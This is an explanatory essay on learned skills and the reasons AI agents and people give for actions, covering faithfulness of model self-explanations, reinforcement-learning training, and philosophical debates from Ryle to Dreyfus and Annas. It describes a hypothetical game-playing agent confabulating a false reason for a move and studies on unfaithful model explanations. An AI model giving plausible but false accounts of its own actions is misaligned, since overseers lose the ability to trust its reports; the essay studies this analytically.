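# Learned skills and the reasons an AI agent can give for its actions

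## What is a learned skill, and what is a reason for an action?

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as moving a game piece, editing a file, or booking a flight. Most of what it can do comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Many agents can also state reasons for what they did. How those stated reasons relate to the ability behind the action is a question about skill and reasons, which philosophers have mostly studied in people.

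Suppose an agent has learned a board game by playing it many thousands of times, with a reward after each win. Two players each start with three counters on their home row of a five-by-five board. On each turn, a player moves one counter forwards or sideways onto an empty square, and the first to get a counter to the opposite row wins. Late in one game, an opposing counter is one step from reaching a corner of the agent's home row, and the agent moves a counter sideways into that corner. The move is good because it stops the opponent from winning next turn. When asked why it moved there, the agent answers that a counter in a corner counts double, although the game has no scoring.

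The question "Why did it do that?" is ambiguous here. If the person asking wants to know whether the move was right, they are asking for a normative reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains a normative reason, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. The opponent's threat is a normative reason for the move, and would have been just as strong a reason if a child had knocked the counter into the corner by accident. Normative reasons can also conflict, as when a joke is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass somebody, which is a reason not to.

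The question may instead be about which consideration the agent acted on. Philosophers call this the motivating reason, and it need not count in favour of the action. In the Encyclopedia's example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it, and an honest Chancellor may act for that reason. A corrupt one may introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

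The agent gives the double value of corners as its motivating reason. The agent may have acted on this rule even though the rule doesn't exist, just as Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. (Philosophers disagree about whether a false consideration is a reason or only an apparent one, but the dispute is partly about words and matters little here.) The agent may instead have been responding to the threat, or to nothing that counts as a consideration. More games would help distinguish these possibilities. One could move the threat to a middle column to see whether the agent still blocks it, and remove the threat to see whether the agent still heads for the corner. If it blocks everywhere and ignores corners that nobody threatens, it is hard to see how the double-value rule could have influenced its play.

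Explanatory reasons are any facts that explain why an action happened, whether or not the agent acted on them. Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful explains the murder, but he broods on her supposed conduct, not on his belief about it. For the game-playing agent, the explanatory reasons include its training history. In earlier games, similar moves in similar positions tended to end in wins, and the rewards made such moves more likely. This history is a good explanation of the move, though no player would count it in the move's favour.

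*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) makes a closely related distinction between the reasons why we act and the reasons for which we act. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping is a reason why they missed it. It isn't a reason for which they missed it, because they didn't consider that they had overslept and decide to stay away on that basis. If they see a doctor because they constantly oversleep, they do act on that consideration. There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, which Sandis finds in its programming and environment. He asks whether a robot can also act in light of considerations that it takes to favour what it does. He thinks this question is important if machines are going to make important decisions for us.

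In an earlier essay, *Are Reasons Like Shampoo?*, Sandis (2019) argued that philosophers expect a "reason for action" to do several jobs at once, like a three-in-one shampoo, and that no single thing can do them all. Jealousy may explain what a person does without being a consideration that the person acts on. Conversely, a reason that someone could have acted on but didn't can make an action intelligible without explaining it. The remark about corners makes the move intelligible in this sense. Sliding a counter into a corner would be sensible if corners counted double, but this doesn't establish why the agent did it.

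### Know-how, skill and habit

The agent can play the board game, whatever one makes of its answer. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is the case, such as that Ithaca is in New York State, from knowing how to do something, such as play the piano. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* traces the modern debate to Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 attacked intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of know-that. Defenders of intellectualism also distinguish knowing how to perform a task from knowing how to explain the way one performs it, and this distinction is useful whichever side is right. An agent could be very good at the game and very bad at describing its own play.

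A skill is an ability that someone acquires by practice or training and that adapts to new circumstances. A habit also comes from practice, but it repeats a fixed pattern. Pavese (2026), in *Skill*, attributes the difference mainly to control. Habitual behaviour can adjust to what happens along the way while the goal stays the same, but skilled behaviour also changes when the goal changes. Out of habit, people can repeat an old movement when they have a new goal. For example, drivers in a car with the steering wheel on the unfamiliar side can reach for the gear stick and hit the door instead, and people who have just moved house can drive to their old address.

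Some people with ideomotor apraxia, a disorder that often follows a stroke, cannot make the sign of the cross when asked, but do it without trouble when they enter a church. Pavese interprets this as losing the skill but keeping the habit. She adds that people can pick up habits by rote repetition, whereas to learn a skill they have to pay some attention to what they are doing and look for mistakes.

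One could apply the same distinction to the board game by changing the goal so that the first player to reach the far row loses. A skilled human player would immediately stop blocking and start clearing the way for the opponent. If the agent receives the new rule in a form it can process but keeps sliding counters into corners, its play looks much more like habit, however many games it won under the old rule.

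The border between skill and habit is not sharp enough to rely on heavily. Pavese herself holds that complex skills are built on habits. A tennis player, for example, relies on trained reflexes that are too quick to choose one by one, but still controls the stroke or the match as a whole. In *Acting automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) objects to the sharp contrast he finds in Ryle. The word "automatically" can be used to explain how someone succeeds without paying attention, or why a performance goes wrong. Hertzberg thinks that Ryle confused these two uses, and that Ryle's opposition between skill and habit depends on the confusion. So acting without thinking does not by itself show that someone is acting from mere habit.

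### How an agent learns, and where it gives reasons

The models behind today's agents are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as layers of simple processing units, joined by connections of varying strength called weights. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the network's performance.

Developers build an AI agent in stages. In pre-training, they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which produces a base model that has broad information but is not specialised for any task. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on a narrower task or behaviour, for example by training a general model on radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, so that actions that earn reward become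 more likely. They then add "scaffolding", the software that connects the model to tools such as a memory or a web browser.

A small network never trained on text could learn to play the board game, but this agent also answers questions, so suppose it began as a language model. Its fluency then comes largely from pre-training on text full of people giving reasons for things, and its play comes from the rewards. This training doesn't guarantee that the agent can access whatever produces its moves when it explains them.

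What reinforcement learning changes is the agent's policy, the mapping from situations to actions that it has after training. For a language model the situation is a question or other input, and the policy gives a probability to each possible output. The developer DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a recipe that shows how the change comes about. For each question, the current policy produces 16 attempts. A program gives each attempt a reward r, and the algorithm then computes how far that attempt stands above or below its group:

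advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. It also limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities, and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. Over about ten thousand such steps, the model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

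A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, with no intermediate text. A language model typically makes one pass for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A small game-playing network can choose its move in a single pass, in which case there is no written reasoning to read.

An agent that writes can give its reasons in a chain of thought, text in which it works through the problem before it answers or acts, or in a post-hoc explanation, which comes after the action. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates both with two responses to a riddle, adapted from real ones. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought immediately gives the wrong answer, "sugar cube", and then defends it with an explanation that covers every clue: a sugar cube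 looks dark once it is in the coffee, and people store it in a high cupboard before they crush it. A model with a chain of thought considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settles on the coffee bean.

Text that an AI agent writes before its answer can affect the answer, because it is part of the input to every later pass. But it may not have done so, and it may leave out other things that did. Order alone is therefore not enough reason to trust this text and distrust an explanation written after the answer.

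### When a stated reason is true of the action

Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the action. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, so a faithful account may sound odd or discreditable. A plausible but false account of one's own behaviour, given without intent to deceive, is a confabulation. The agent's answer was a confabulation if the double-value rule had no part in its play and it was not trying to mislead anybody. Experimenters can look for confabulation by training a model on a rule they know and asking the model to state it.

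*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own outputs, gives general reasons to be suspicious of them. It points out that a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without information about how that process went. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision it is supposed to explain. Because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, the paper questions whether existing tests of faithfulness suit these explanations at all.

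Despite these arguments, a model's explanations can help predict its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well predictor models could foresee what another model would do, with and without that model's explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, which would be very hard to explain if stated reasons had nothing to do with behaviour. Some explanations were misleading, though. One model explained its choice in a dilemma about whether to swerve, but when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve, contrary to its explanation. An explanation can also predict behaviour fairly well without describing what went on inside the model, much as a friend may predict someone's choices without access to their thoughts.

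Training can leave this gap when no reward depends on whether the written reasons match what produced the answer. This was the case in DeepSeek's recipe. DeepSeek rewarded its early model, R1-Zero, for a correct final answer and for putting the working and the answer in their designated places. It deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning itself. Since the algorithm scores each attempt as a whole, it reinforces whatever working came before a right answer, accurate or not. For the later model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the working in one language and a safety reward that covered both the working and the answer. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary.

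That is one developer's method, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes how little the public knows about how most advanced models are developed, so "usually" is a judgement here, not a count. Developers can also train a model on the account itself. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, estimated which features of an input had mattered to a model's answer, built one-word explanations from the estimates, and trained models on them. Faithfulness improved on all three of their classification tasks, with signs that the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. But someone has to build that check, and its quality depends on how well they estimate which features mattered.

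Ordinary reward training rewards an agent's action without requiring a reason for it, and usually nothing checks whether the agent's account of the action is true. The board-game agent was rewarded for winning. It would have received the same reward if it had cited the opponent's threat, cited the double value of corners, or given no reason.

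## Does skilled action need reasons that the agent could state?

A person could also learn the board game just by playing it. After a few hundred games she might block every threat, but be able to say only that a move looked right. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be a gap in her skill, and some doubt that she would need a reason for the move at all.

### Ryle's regress argument

Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people can act intelligently without first considering a rule or proposition about how to act and then carrying it out, though he did not deny that they sometimes do this. He called the view that they must do so the intellectualist legend. On that view, a chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before cooking from it, and a chess player would have to run through the relevant tactical maxims before each good move.

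He begins with people who act intelligently without any rules to consult. A witty person can make good jokes and recognise bad ones, but can't give anyone a recipe for them. People avoided fallacies before Aristotle formulated the rules of reasoning, and he could extract those rules only because people were already reasoning, sometimes well and sometimes badly.

One might answer that the witty person does consult rules, but too quickly to notice. Ryle's main argument applies to quick and unnoticed consultation as well:

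1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the agent has first considered a suitable proposition about how to do it, and has considered it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. By step 1, the agent can consider that proposition intelligently only after intelligently considering another one, about how to consider it.
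4. The same goes for the further proposition, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Ryle defends step 2 by arguing that an agent who uses a rule has to think of a relevant one and then apply it to the situation. Thinking of a relevant rule takes good sense, since a hero about to swim out to a drowning man might foolishly call to mind a cooking recipe. Applying the rule is a further task because a rule is always more general than the situation. A soldier may accept all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy and still be a poor general. If he needed further rules to apply those principles well, he could misapply the further rules too.

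Ryle holds that a skill is a complex disposition to do many different things in different circumstances. A soldier who hits the bull's-eye may have been lucky. To find out, we would check whether he can hit it again when the wind picks up or the target moves, whether his misses get closer, and what advice he gives his neighbour. His explanation of the shot is also evidence, but only alongside the rest. If a drunk chess player makes a brilliant move, his inability to explain it suggests luck, and so do his other moves, most of which are illegal or pointless.

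A boy who plays chess correctly may never have heard the rules, or may have learned them by heart and since forgotten how to state them. He can still teach a beginner by making correct moves and taking back the beginner's wrong ones. Ryle says this boy knows how to play, and that a boy who can recite the rules but can't make the moves does not.

The example is about rules, however, and a boy who can't state the rule for how knights move might still be able to give a reason for his move, such as that he moved his knight to save it. Ryle observes that people can ask for someone's grounds for a belief, but not for her grounds for being good at cards. They can still ask why she played the queen, and the regress argument doesn't show whether she must have an answer.

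### The intellectualist reply

Many philosophers think Carl Ginet refuted the regress argument in 1975. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he pointed out that someone leaving a room may turn the knob and push the door automatically, using her knowledge that the door opens that way without stating it to herself. If people can use know-that without first considering it, then know-how can be a kind of know-that without starting a regress.

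Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson made this point central to their defence of intellectualism in *Knowing How* (2001). On their reading, Ryle assumes that people use know-how whenever they act, and that they contemplate a proposition whenever they use know-that. The first assumption is plausible only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how to digest it. The regress therefore works only if contemplating a proposition is also an intentional action. But in that case the second assumption fails, because Ginet's example shows that people can use what they know without contemplating it.

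In *Against Intellectualism*, Noë (2005) doesn't defend Ryle's own regress argument, but he thinks a similar one succeeds. He suggests that the contemplation may be intentional but unconscious, though there seems to be no good reason to think that such contemplation happens every time somebody opens a door.

On Stanley and Williamson's account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and knows this in a practical guise. Someone watching a cyclist could learn that this is a way for her to ride too, without yet knowing it in a practical guise. Such knowledge can be tacit, guiding what she does even though she may be unable to put it into words. *Skill* (Stanley and Williamson 2017) quotes Stanley's example of a baseball outfielder who automatically raises his glove at the right moment. Knowing when to raise it looks like knowing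 a fact. If he can act on that knowledge automatically, then knowing how to catch could also be knowledge of facts, even though he catches automatically.

This seems to be a successful defence of the claim that know-how is a kind of know-that. But Ryle aimed the regress at the claim that a person must consider a proposition before she acts intelligently, and Stanley and Williamson reject that claim too. Neither side, then, thinks that a skilled person must be able to recite such a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that recent writers have misappropriated Ryle, partly by ignoring most of his other arguments.

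Weatherson (2016), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, thinks that the regress is still a problem for part of intellectualism. Even if agents don't have to contemplate anything, something has to make them use the relevant knowledge. Stanley holds that this happens automatically, so it can go well or badly but can't be intelligent or stupid. Weatherson disagrees, because he thinks it is stupid to forget a friend's birthday, although people rarely decide to forget. Similarly, someone predicting whether a party will go well is smart to check whether the guest who usually ruins parties will be there, and stupid to worry about an alien invasion.

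Weatherson concludes that intelligence lies partly in where a person's thinking starts, and he doubts that this part is know-that. In one of his examples, Alice knows that what she spent on her video equipment is no reason to keep it, but she can't stop thinking about the money while she decides. In another, Bob would readily agree, if asked, that recasting his mathematical puzzle in terms of pairs of integers might help. But nobody asks, the idea never occurs to him, and he doesn't solve the puzzle.

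An intellectualist could reply that Alice and Bob lack some further practical knowledge. But this makes knowledge so similar to ability that it is hard to see what the two sides would still disagree about. Either way, the examples show that someone can state the right consideration and still fail to act well on it. Ryle's witty person is the opposite case, someone who does well but has no consideration to state.

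### Dreyfus on expertise without rules

Ryle's skilled agent is still thinking what she is doing, in the sense that she takes care and corrects her mistakes. Hubert Dreyfus went further and held that experts at their best don't think about what they are doing at all. He and his brother Stuart developed this view in a 1980 report, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, where they argued that people rely less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience as they become skilled.

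*Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes the stages an adult passes through when she learns a skill from an instructor. A novice driver follows rules based on features anybody can recognise, such as the rule to shift into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also uses features she has learned to recognise from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine. Soon she notices more features than she can handle. To become competent, she has to choose a plan that lets her ignore most of them, and because she chose it herself, she feels responsible when it goes wrong. A competent driver who comes off a motorway too fast works out whether to brake, and feels relieved if she gets round the bend.

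Dreyfus thinks this emotional involvement helps the learner move beyond rules. Good and bad experiences strengthen some of her responses and weaken others, and an ability to tell situations apart gradually replaces her rules. A proficient driver sees immediately that she is going too fast on a wet bend, but still has to decide what to do. An expert slows down without comparing alternatives. Excellent chess players can make a move every five to ten seconds without playing much worse, and Dreyfus cites an estimate that a master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. Rousse and Dreyfus later expanded the scheme to six stages in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*. They complain that much of the literature stops before proficiency, and so makes skill look more rational than it is.

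Someone might object that the expert still follows the rules unconsciously. In a 2005 address, Dreyfus says this is like supposing that the training wheels on a child's bicycle are still there but have become invisible. *Battle of Myths* (2019) discusses this passage. The comparison is a good image but a weak argument, because we can see that training wheels have come off a bicycle but can't see in the same way whether a rule has stopped influencing a driver.

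Dreyfus finds better support in phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that starts by describing experience. From Martin Heidegger he took the idea that tools drop out of awareness while work is going well. A carpenter just hammers, though she may notice the hammer if it is too heavy for the job. From Maurice Merleau-Ponty he took the idea that learning changes how the world looks to the learner, instead of adding rules or memories to her mind. Situations come to "solicit" particular responses from her, and if a response works badly, she learns to make finer distinctions. Merleau-Ponty called this loop the intentional arc. He also thought that the body tends towards a "maximal grip" on things, as when people move to the best distance for seeing something without deciding to. White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, notes that Dreyfus used this skilful coping instead of deliberation as the model of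 human intelligence and agency.

If Dreyfus is right, it isn't obvious how an expert can act for a reason. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, explain that on his view an expert responds directly to her situation, without mentally representing its relevant features or her goal. They admit that this can make experts look like zombies, or like iron filings near a magnet. In his defence, they compare a driver's journeys to work on two days. On Monday she is rested, shifts gear smoothly and speeds up a little when a yellow light allows it. On Tuesday she is arguing with her spouse by voice text, grinds the gears, and remembers only when she gets to work that she has an appointment across town. She is absorbed on both days, but she is absorbed in driving only on Monday, and a passenger could tell the difference.

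The example distinguishes skilled driving from driving on autopilot, but it doesn't identify the driver's reasons. On Monday she might speed up at the yellow light because she is late or because she enjoys it, and she could be equally absorbed in the road either way. Gehrman and Schwenkler point out that people who make a familiar turn without noticing can still say afterwards that they did it to avoid traffic. Dreyfus can accept this, since he denies only that they must have had the reason in mind at the time, but he then needs to explain what makes their later answer true.

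O'Connor points out a more worrying consequence in *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest*. If expert action is free of reasons, nobody can ask whether the expert is acting on the wrong ones. For example, a doctor may have learned over thirty years to take some patients' pain less seriously than others', and may do so as fluently as the rest of her work. We would want to be able to criticise her reasons even if she never thinks about them.

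### McDowell's reply, and what is left of the dispute

Dreyfus directed his 2005 address at John McDowell, who thinks an action can involve rationality even if the agent doesn't step back to reflect. In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell had argued that perception already involves conceptual capacities, which a person can also use in active thinking, including thinking about whether her own reasons are good. He says something similar about skilled action in his replies to Dreyfus. A woman who catches a Frisbee needn't deliberate, but the catch is something she does, not just a movement of her arm, and McDowell takes some awareness of doing it to be part of acting.

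Dreyfus had read McDowell as saying that experts apply general concepts from a detached standpoint. In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) withdraws this reading. He accepts that McDowell's concepts can be specific to a situation, and that McDowell never thought the mind was at its best when detached from action. But he still disagrees with McDowell's claim that "in action there must always be an 'I do'".

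Dreyfus distinguishes involved coping from absorbed coping. A learner who responds to a coach is involved in what she is doing and aware of herself doing it. In absorbed coping, which he regards as involved coping at its best, this self-awareness disappears. He cites Jean-Paul Sartre, who wrote that when he runs after a streetcar there is no "I" in his experience, only things that attract or repel him. Dreyfus also heard a chess grandmaster say that, under extreme time pressure, his arm sometimes makes a move before he can take in the position. Cheng, in *Self, Action, and Passivity*, points out that this objection is new, because Dreyfus's original contrast was between detached rule-following and coping with a specific situation.

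Dreyfus mainly argues that people exercise their capacities on some occasions and not on others, so an expert's ability to become aware of what she is doing doesn't show that she was using that ability all along. Sean Kelly, whom Gehrman and Schwenkler quote, makes a similar point with the example of a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he looks.

This is a fair challenge, and McDowell needs to explain what it means for a capacity to be at work when the agent isn't aware of using it. Dreyfus's other argument is less convincing. He thinks that experts generally perform worse when they pay attention to their performance, and he argues that this wouldn't happen if they monitored themselves all the time. But McDowell doesn't have to claim that experts monitor themselves. A speaker's grasp of grammar can shape her sentence while she thinks only about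 what she wants to say.

The evidence from experience is also hard to check. Sartre admitted that when he looked back, he couldn't help remembering himself as the one chasing the streetcar. But he claimed that the original experience leaves a trace without any "I" in it, and Dreyfus accepts this. Someone who remembers only the version with an "I" in it has no obvious way to confirm the claim.

Dreyfus and McDowell agree that an expert does not deliberate before every move or consult general rules, and that she can stop and reflect. Dreyfus even says that absorbed coping is the agent's own, and that she takes responsibility for it, because she can break it off. The two disagree about what lies behind her answer when someone interrupts her and asks what she is doing. McDowell thinks it draws on an awareness that was already part of the action. Dreyfus thinks the awareness may begin with the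 interruption, and that her body was responding well without it. He also suggests that such responses are the background that makes conceptual thought possible, while McDowell rejects the idea that bodily skill is a foundation on which reason is built. It is hard to think of an observation that would settle the matter, since both can expect her to give the same answer.

### Acting for reasons without deliberating

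Several philosophers think an expert can act for reasons without having them in mind, though Dreyfus tends to assume she can't. Peter Railton, in *Practical Competence and Fluent Agency* (2009), uses a regress argument much like Ryle's. If an agent could act for a reason only after judging or choosing that she should, that judgment or choice would need an earlier one, and she would never get started. At some point she has to rely on a competence that she doesn't direct. Railton calls people who do this well fluent agents, and he thinks they can act for reasons when they do it. For example, a good host may draw a guest into the conversation without interrupting her own story. She does it because he looks lonely, and she would have left him alone if he had been enjoying the view.

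The important feature of this example is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to act differently when the reasons are different. The description of the Monday driver seems to have left this out. If she would have braked at the yellow light on a day when she had plenty of time, being late was probably her reason for speeding up, whether or not she thought about it. The test is rough, because she might have had a second reason that would have led her to speed up even with plenty of time.

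Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012) that deliberation is itself something people do for reasons. A chess player may think longer about a move because the position is dangerous. If she had to deliberate before doing anything for a reason, she would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on. People must therefore be able to respond to some reasons without deliberating, and it would be odd if thinking were the only thing they could do this way. They see deliberation as a way to improve one's responses to reasons, not as what makes those responses possible.

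Arpaly and Schroeder think acting for a reason requires more than a match between the action and a good reason. The agent's beliefs and desires must bring about the action because they make sense of it, so an expert who does the right thing by coincidence hasn't acted for that reason. Dreyfus would not accept this, since he thinks absorbed coping doesn't depend on such mental states. But Arpaly and Schroeder don't require the agent to attend to these beliefs and desires, so a grandmaster's rapid play is not a counterexample to their view.

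In her earlier book *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argued that an agent's reasons can even conflict with the agent's own account of them. Her example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that it is wrong to help him. Arpaly thinks that Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and that he acts for this reason although he could never offer it as a justification. One could object that Huck is just fond of Jim. Knowing how Huck would treat a stranger escaping from slavery would help to test this objection. Asking him to justify himself would not help much, because he would say that he had done wrong.

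### Giving an account

Julia Annas sets a higher standard in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), which argues that virtues are like practical skills. She holds that skilled people must be able to explain what they do and why. Philosophers often call this the articulacy requirement. It goes back to Plato's *Gorgias*, in which Socrates refuses to call anything a craft if its practitioners can't explain why it works. He calls pastry-cooking a knack because the cook knows from experience what people enjoy but can't explain why they enjoy it, whereas a doctor understands the body and can give the reason for a treatment.

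Annas defends the requirement by looking at how people learn. An apprentice electrician who merely copies his teacher's wiring will make mistakes in a house with a different layout. He has to find out which features of the job mattered and why, and this is much easier if his teacher can tell him. To improve on what he has learned, he also has to ask whether the teacher was right. Annas accepts that an expert pianist doesn't go through her reasons as she plays, but she doesn't think this turns the playing into mindless routine, because the pianist can still recover the reasons when she needs them.

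Ryle's witty person fails this test, and so do many people whom everyone considers skilled. Annas could say that they have a knack or a natural gift, but a person who can be funny about new subjects, in new company, seems to adapt as well as many doctors do. Teachers don't all have to be articulate either, since Ryle's chess player could teach by example. Annas is more persuasive about new situations. The electrician can't demonstrate every possible layout, but an explanation can cover layouts that neither teacher nor pupil has seen. This is a good reason to want teachers to be articulate, but it doesn't clearly show that inarticulate people lack skill.

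Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often think about what they are doing, even when performing at their best. A dancer may concentrate on the line of her arm in the middle of a performance, and athletes who want to improve can't rely entirely on reflex. If Montero is right, Dreyfus is wrong to treat unreflective action as the only way to perform well.

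Dreyfus's favourite evidence on the other side was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who lost the ability to make an easy throw to first base, apparently because he had begun to think about it. In his 2007 response, Dreyfus concedes that the cause may have been a peculiar kind of reflection, perhaps an attempt to control each small movement of the throw separately. He still insists that ordinary self-monitoring, even noticing that things are going well, is enough to make an expert perform worse. Montero's dancers are evidence against such a general claim. But they don't show that skill requires conscious thought, since other experts may manage without it. Whether experts can accurately report the thoughts they do have is a separate question.

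### Having reasons and being able to say them

On most of these positions, an agent can have a reason without being able to state it, though not all the philosophers put the question in these terms.

| Position | Must the skilled agent have reasons for what she does? | Must she be able to say them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ryle | She must act with care and apply standards, but needn't consider reasons first | No, though her explanations are some evidence of skill |
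| Stanley and Williamson | She must know a way to do it, which is knowledge of a fact | No, her knowledge may be tacit |
| Dreyfus | Not while she is absorbed, when the situation draws the response from her | No, and attending to what she is doing may make her perform worse |
| McDowell | Yes, rationality is at work in the action itself | She needs the capacity to reflect on what she is doing, but needn't use it |
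| Railton | She can act for reasons by responding to them fluently | No |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | She can act for reasons without deliberating, if the right beliefs and desires produce the action | No, and she may sincerely deny them |
| Annas | Yes | Yes, at least when someone asks |
| Montero | She often has them consciously in mind | Not as a condition of skill |

The woman who blocks a threat in the board game can say only that the move looked right. Ryle would watch what she does when the threat comes from somewhere else. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the threat was her reason if she moved because she noticed it and wanted to stop it. Dreyfus would say that the position prompted her move. Annas would want her to keep learning until she could say what the move was for.

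We can tell whether a player can play by watching her, so Annas's requirement that she be able to state her reasons seems too strong for that purpose. The requirement is more reasonable when she has to convince someone who thinks her move was a mistake, because "it looked right" gives that person nothing to check.

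## How well do skilled people explain what they do?

A player who says only that her move looked right hasn't explained much, but she hasn't said anything false. Psychologists have found that skilled people often go further and give confident but wrong accounts of their own performance. Anyone judging an AI agent's explanations should know this, because it is easy to hold the agent to a standard that people don't meet.

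### Catching a ball

People who can catch usually know at once whether to run forwards or backwards for a ball thrown straight at them. They seem to manage this by controlling the angle at which they look up at the ball. Suppose the ball is in the air for a total time T, approaches at a constant horizontal speed u, and starts and finishes at the catcher's eye level. If she is standing in the right place and we ignore air resistance, then at time t:

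height of the ball above her eyes = ½gt(T − t)

horizontal distance left = u(T − t)

tangent of the gaze angle = height / distance = gt / 2u

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. The tangent rises at a steady rate, so the angle keeps rising, more and more slowly, until the ball arrives, even though the ball spends half its flight falling. If the ball is going to drop in front of her, the angle eventually starts to fall, and if the ball is going over her head, the angle rises faster and faster. A catcher who runs so that the angle keeps rising at a slowing rate will therefore meet the ball without working out where it will land.

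Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, tested whether catchers know that they do this. They first asked 18 people, who all considered themselves above average at ball games, how they would know whether to move. Only one, a physics graduate student working from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was wrong about how catchers use it. Some of the others just cited experience. The rest said they looked for the highest point of the ball's flight, and ran forwards if it was closer to the thrower than to them. They can't be doing this, because fielders start running the right way before the ball reaches its highest point, and someone facing the ball can't see when it gets there.

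To test whether these people knew about the angle but hadn't thought to mention it, the researchers explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change for balls on five different paths. Accuracy ranged from 98% to 28%, and was lowest for a ball caught at eye level, where the right answer describes the signal that catchers rely on. The students were about equally confident on all five paths, and the best players did no better than the rest. Most assumed that their gaze would go up and then down because the ball does, but anyone who ran so that their gaze did this would never catch the ball.

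In a third experiment, nine students caught balls while thinking about the angle of their gaze, then immediately chose one of seven descriptions of how it had changed. For the catch closest to eye level, only one chose correctly. Six said the angle rose and then stayed constant, which is nearly right, since the rise does slow down. The other two said it dropped sharply at the end, but the video showed it rising throughout. The sample is small, but shyness or a lack of words is unlikely to explain this last mistake.

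Reed and colleagues defend the theory that catchers use the angle of gaze on the grounds that it accounts for 99% of the variance in earlier data on catching. They add that any other signal would have to be so closely related to the angle that people who knew the signal could work out the angle from it. They think catchers can't report the rule because it exists only in the strengths of connections between neurons, not in concepts catchers could put into words. McLeod and Maass had earlier evolved a small artificial neural network to intercept balls, and after about 50 generations it ran the way catchers do.

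### What golfers remember of a putt

Golfers often take lessons, but skilled ones may still leave out steps when they describe their technique. In 2001 Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr had novice and expert golfers take at least 70 putts, then describe the last one in writing so that a friend could repeat it. The novices mentioned about two more mechanical steps on average than the experts, such as how they held the putter. Beilock and Carr took this as evidence that experts no longer control the stroke step by step, and so have less of it to remember. In a later experiment, described in *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, Beilock, Wierenga and Carr gave experienced golfers an oddly shaped putter that forced them to attend to the stroke again, and their memories of individual putts returned.

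Paying attention to a putting stroke can also make it worse. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, Beilock, Carr and colleagues had 21 experienced golfers putt at a target less than two metres away. During practice, their balls stopped an average of 15.1 cm from the target. When the golfers also had to listen for a particular tone, the average was 13.7 cm, which was not significantly different. When they had to say "stop" at the moment their swing ended, it rose to 19.4 cm. Expert footballers likewise dribbled better with their right foot when distracted, but better with their weaker left foot when they paid attention to it.

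These results support Dreyfus's claim that attention disrupts expert performance, at least for movements that are already fluent. But the researchers had the golfers monitor the end of their swing, which golfers don't normally do. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson's *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* cites a study by Toner and Moran in which expert golfers consciously corrected a flaw in their own technique and putted as well as before. That result is closer to what Montero says about dancers.

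Explaining a movement may make it harder to perform afterwards. In Flegal and Anderson's *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, golfers learned an unusual putt and then spent a few minutes either describing it or doing something unrelated. The University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills* reports that, among the 80 golfers, the more skilled ones needed twice as many attempts to sink the putt again if they had described it. Even the more skilled golfers were only intermediate players, so it isn't clear that the same would happen to a professional.

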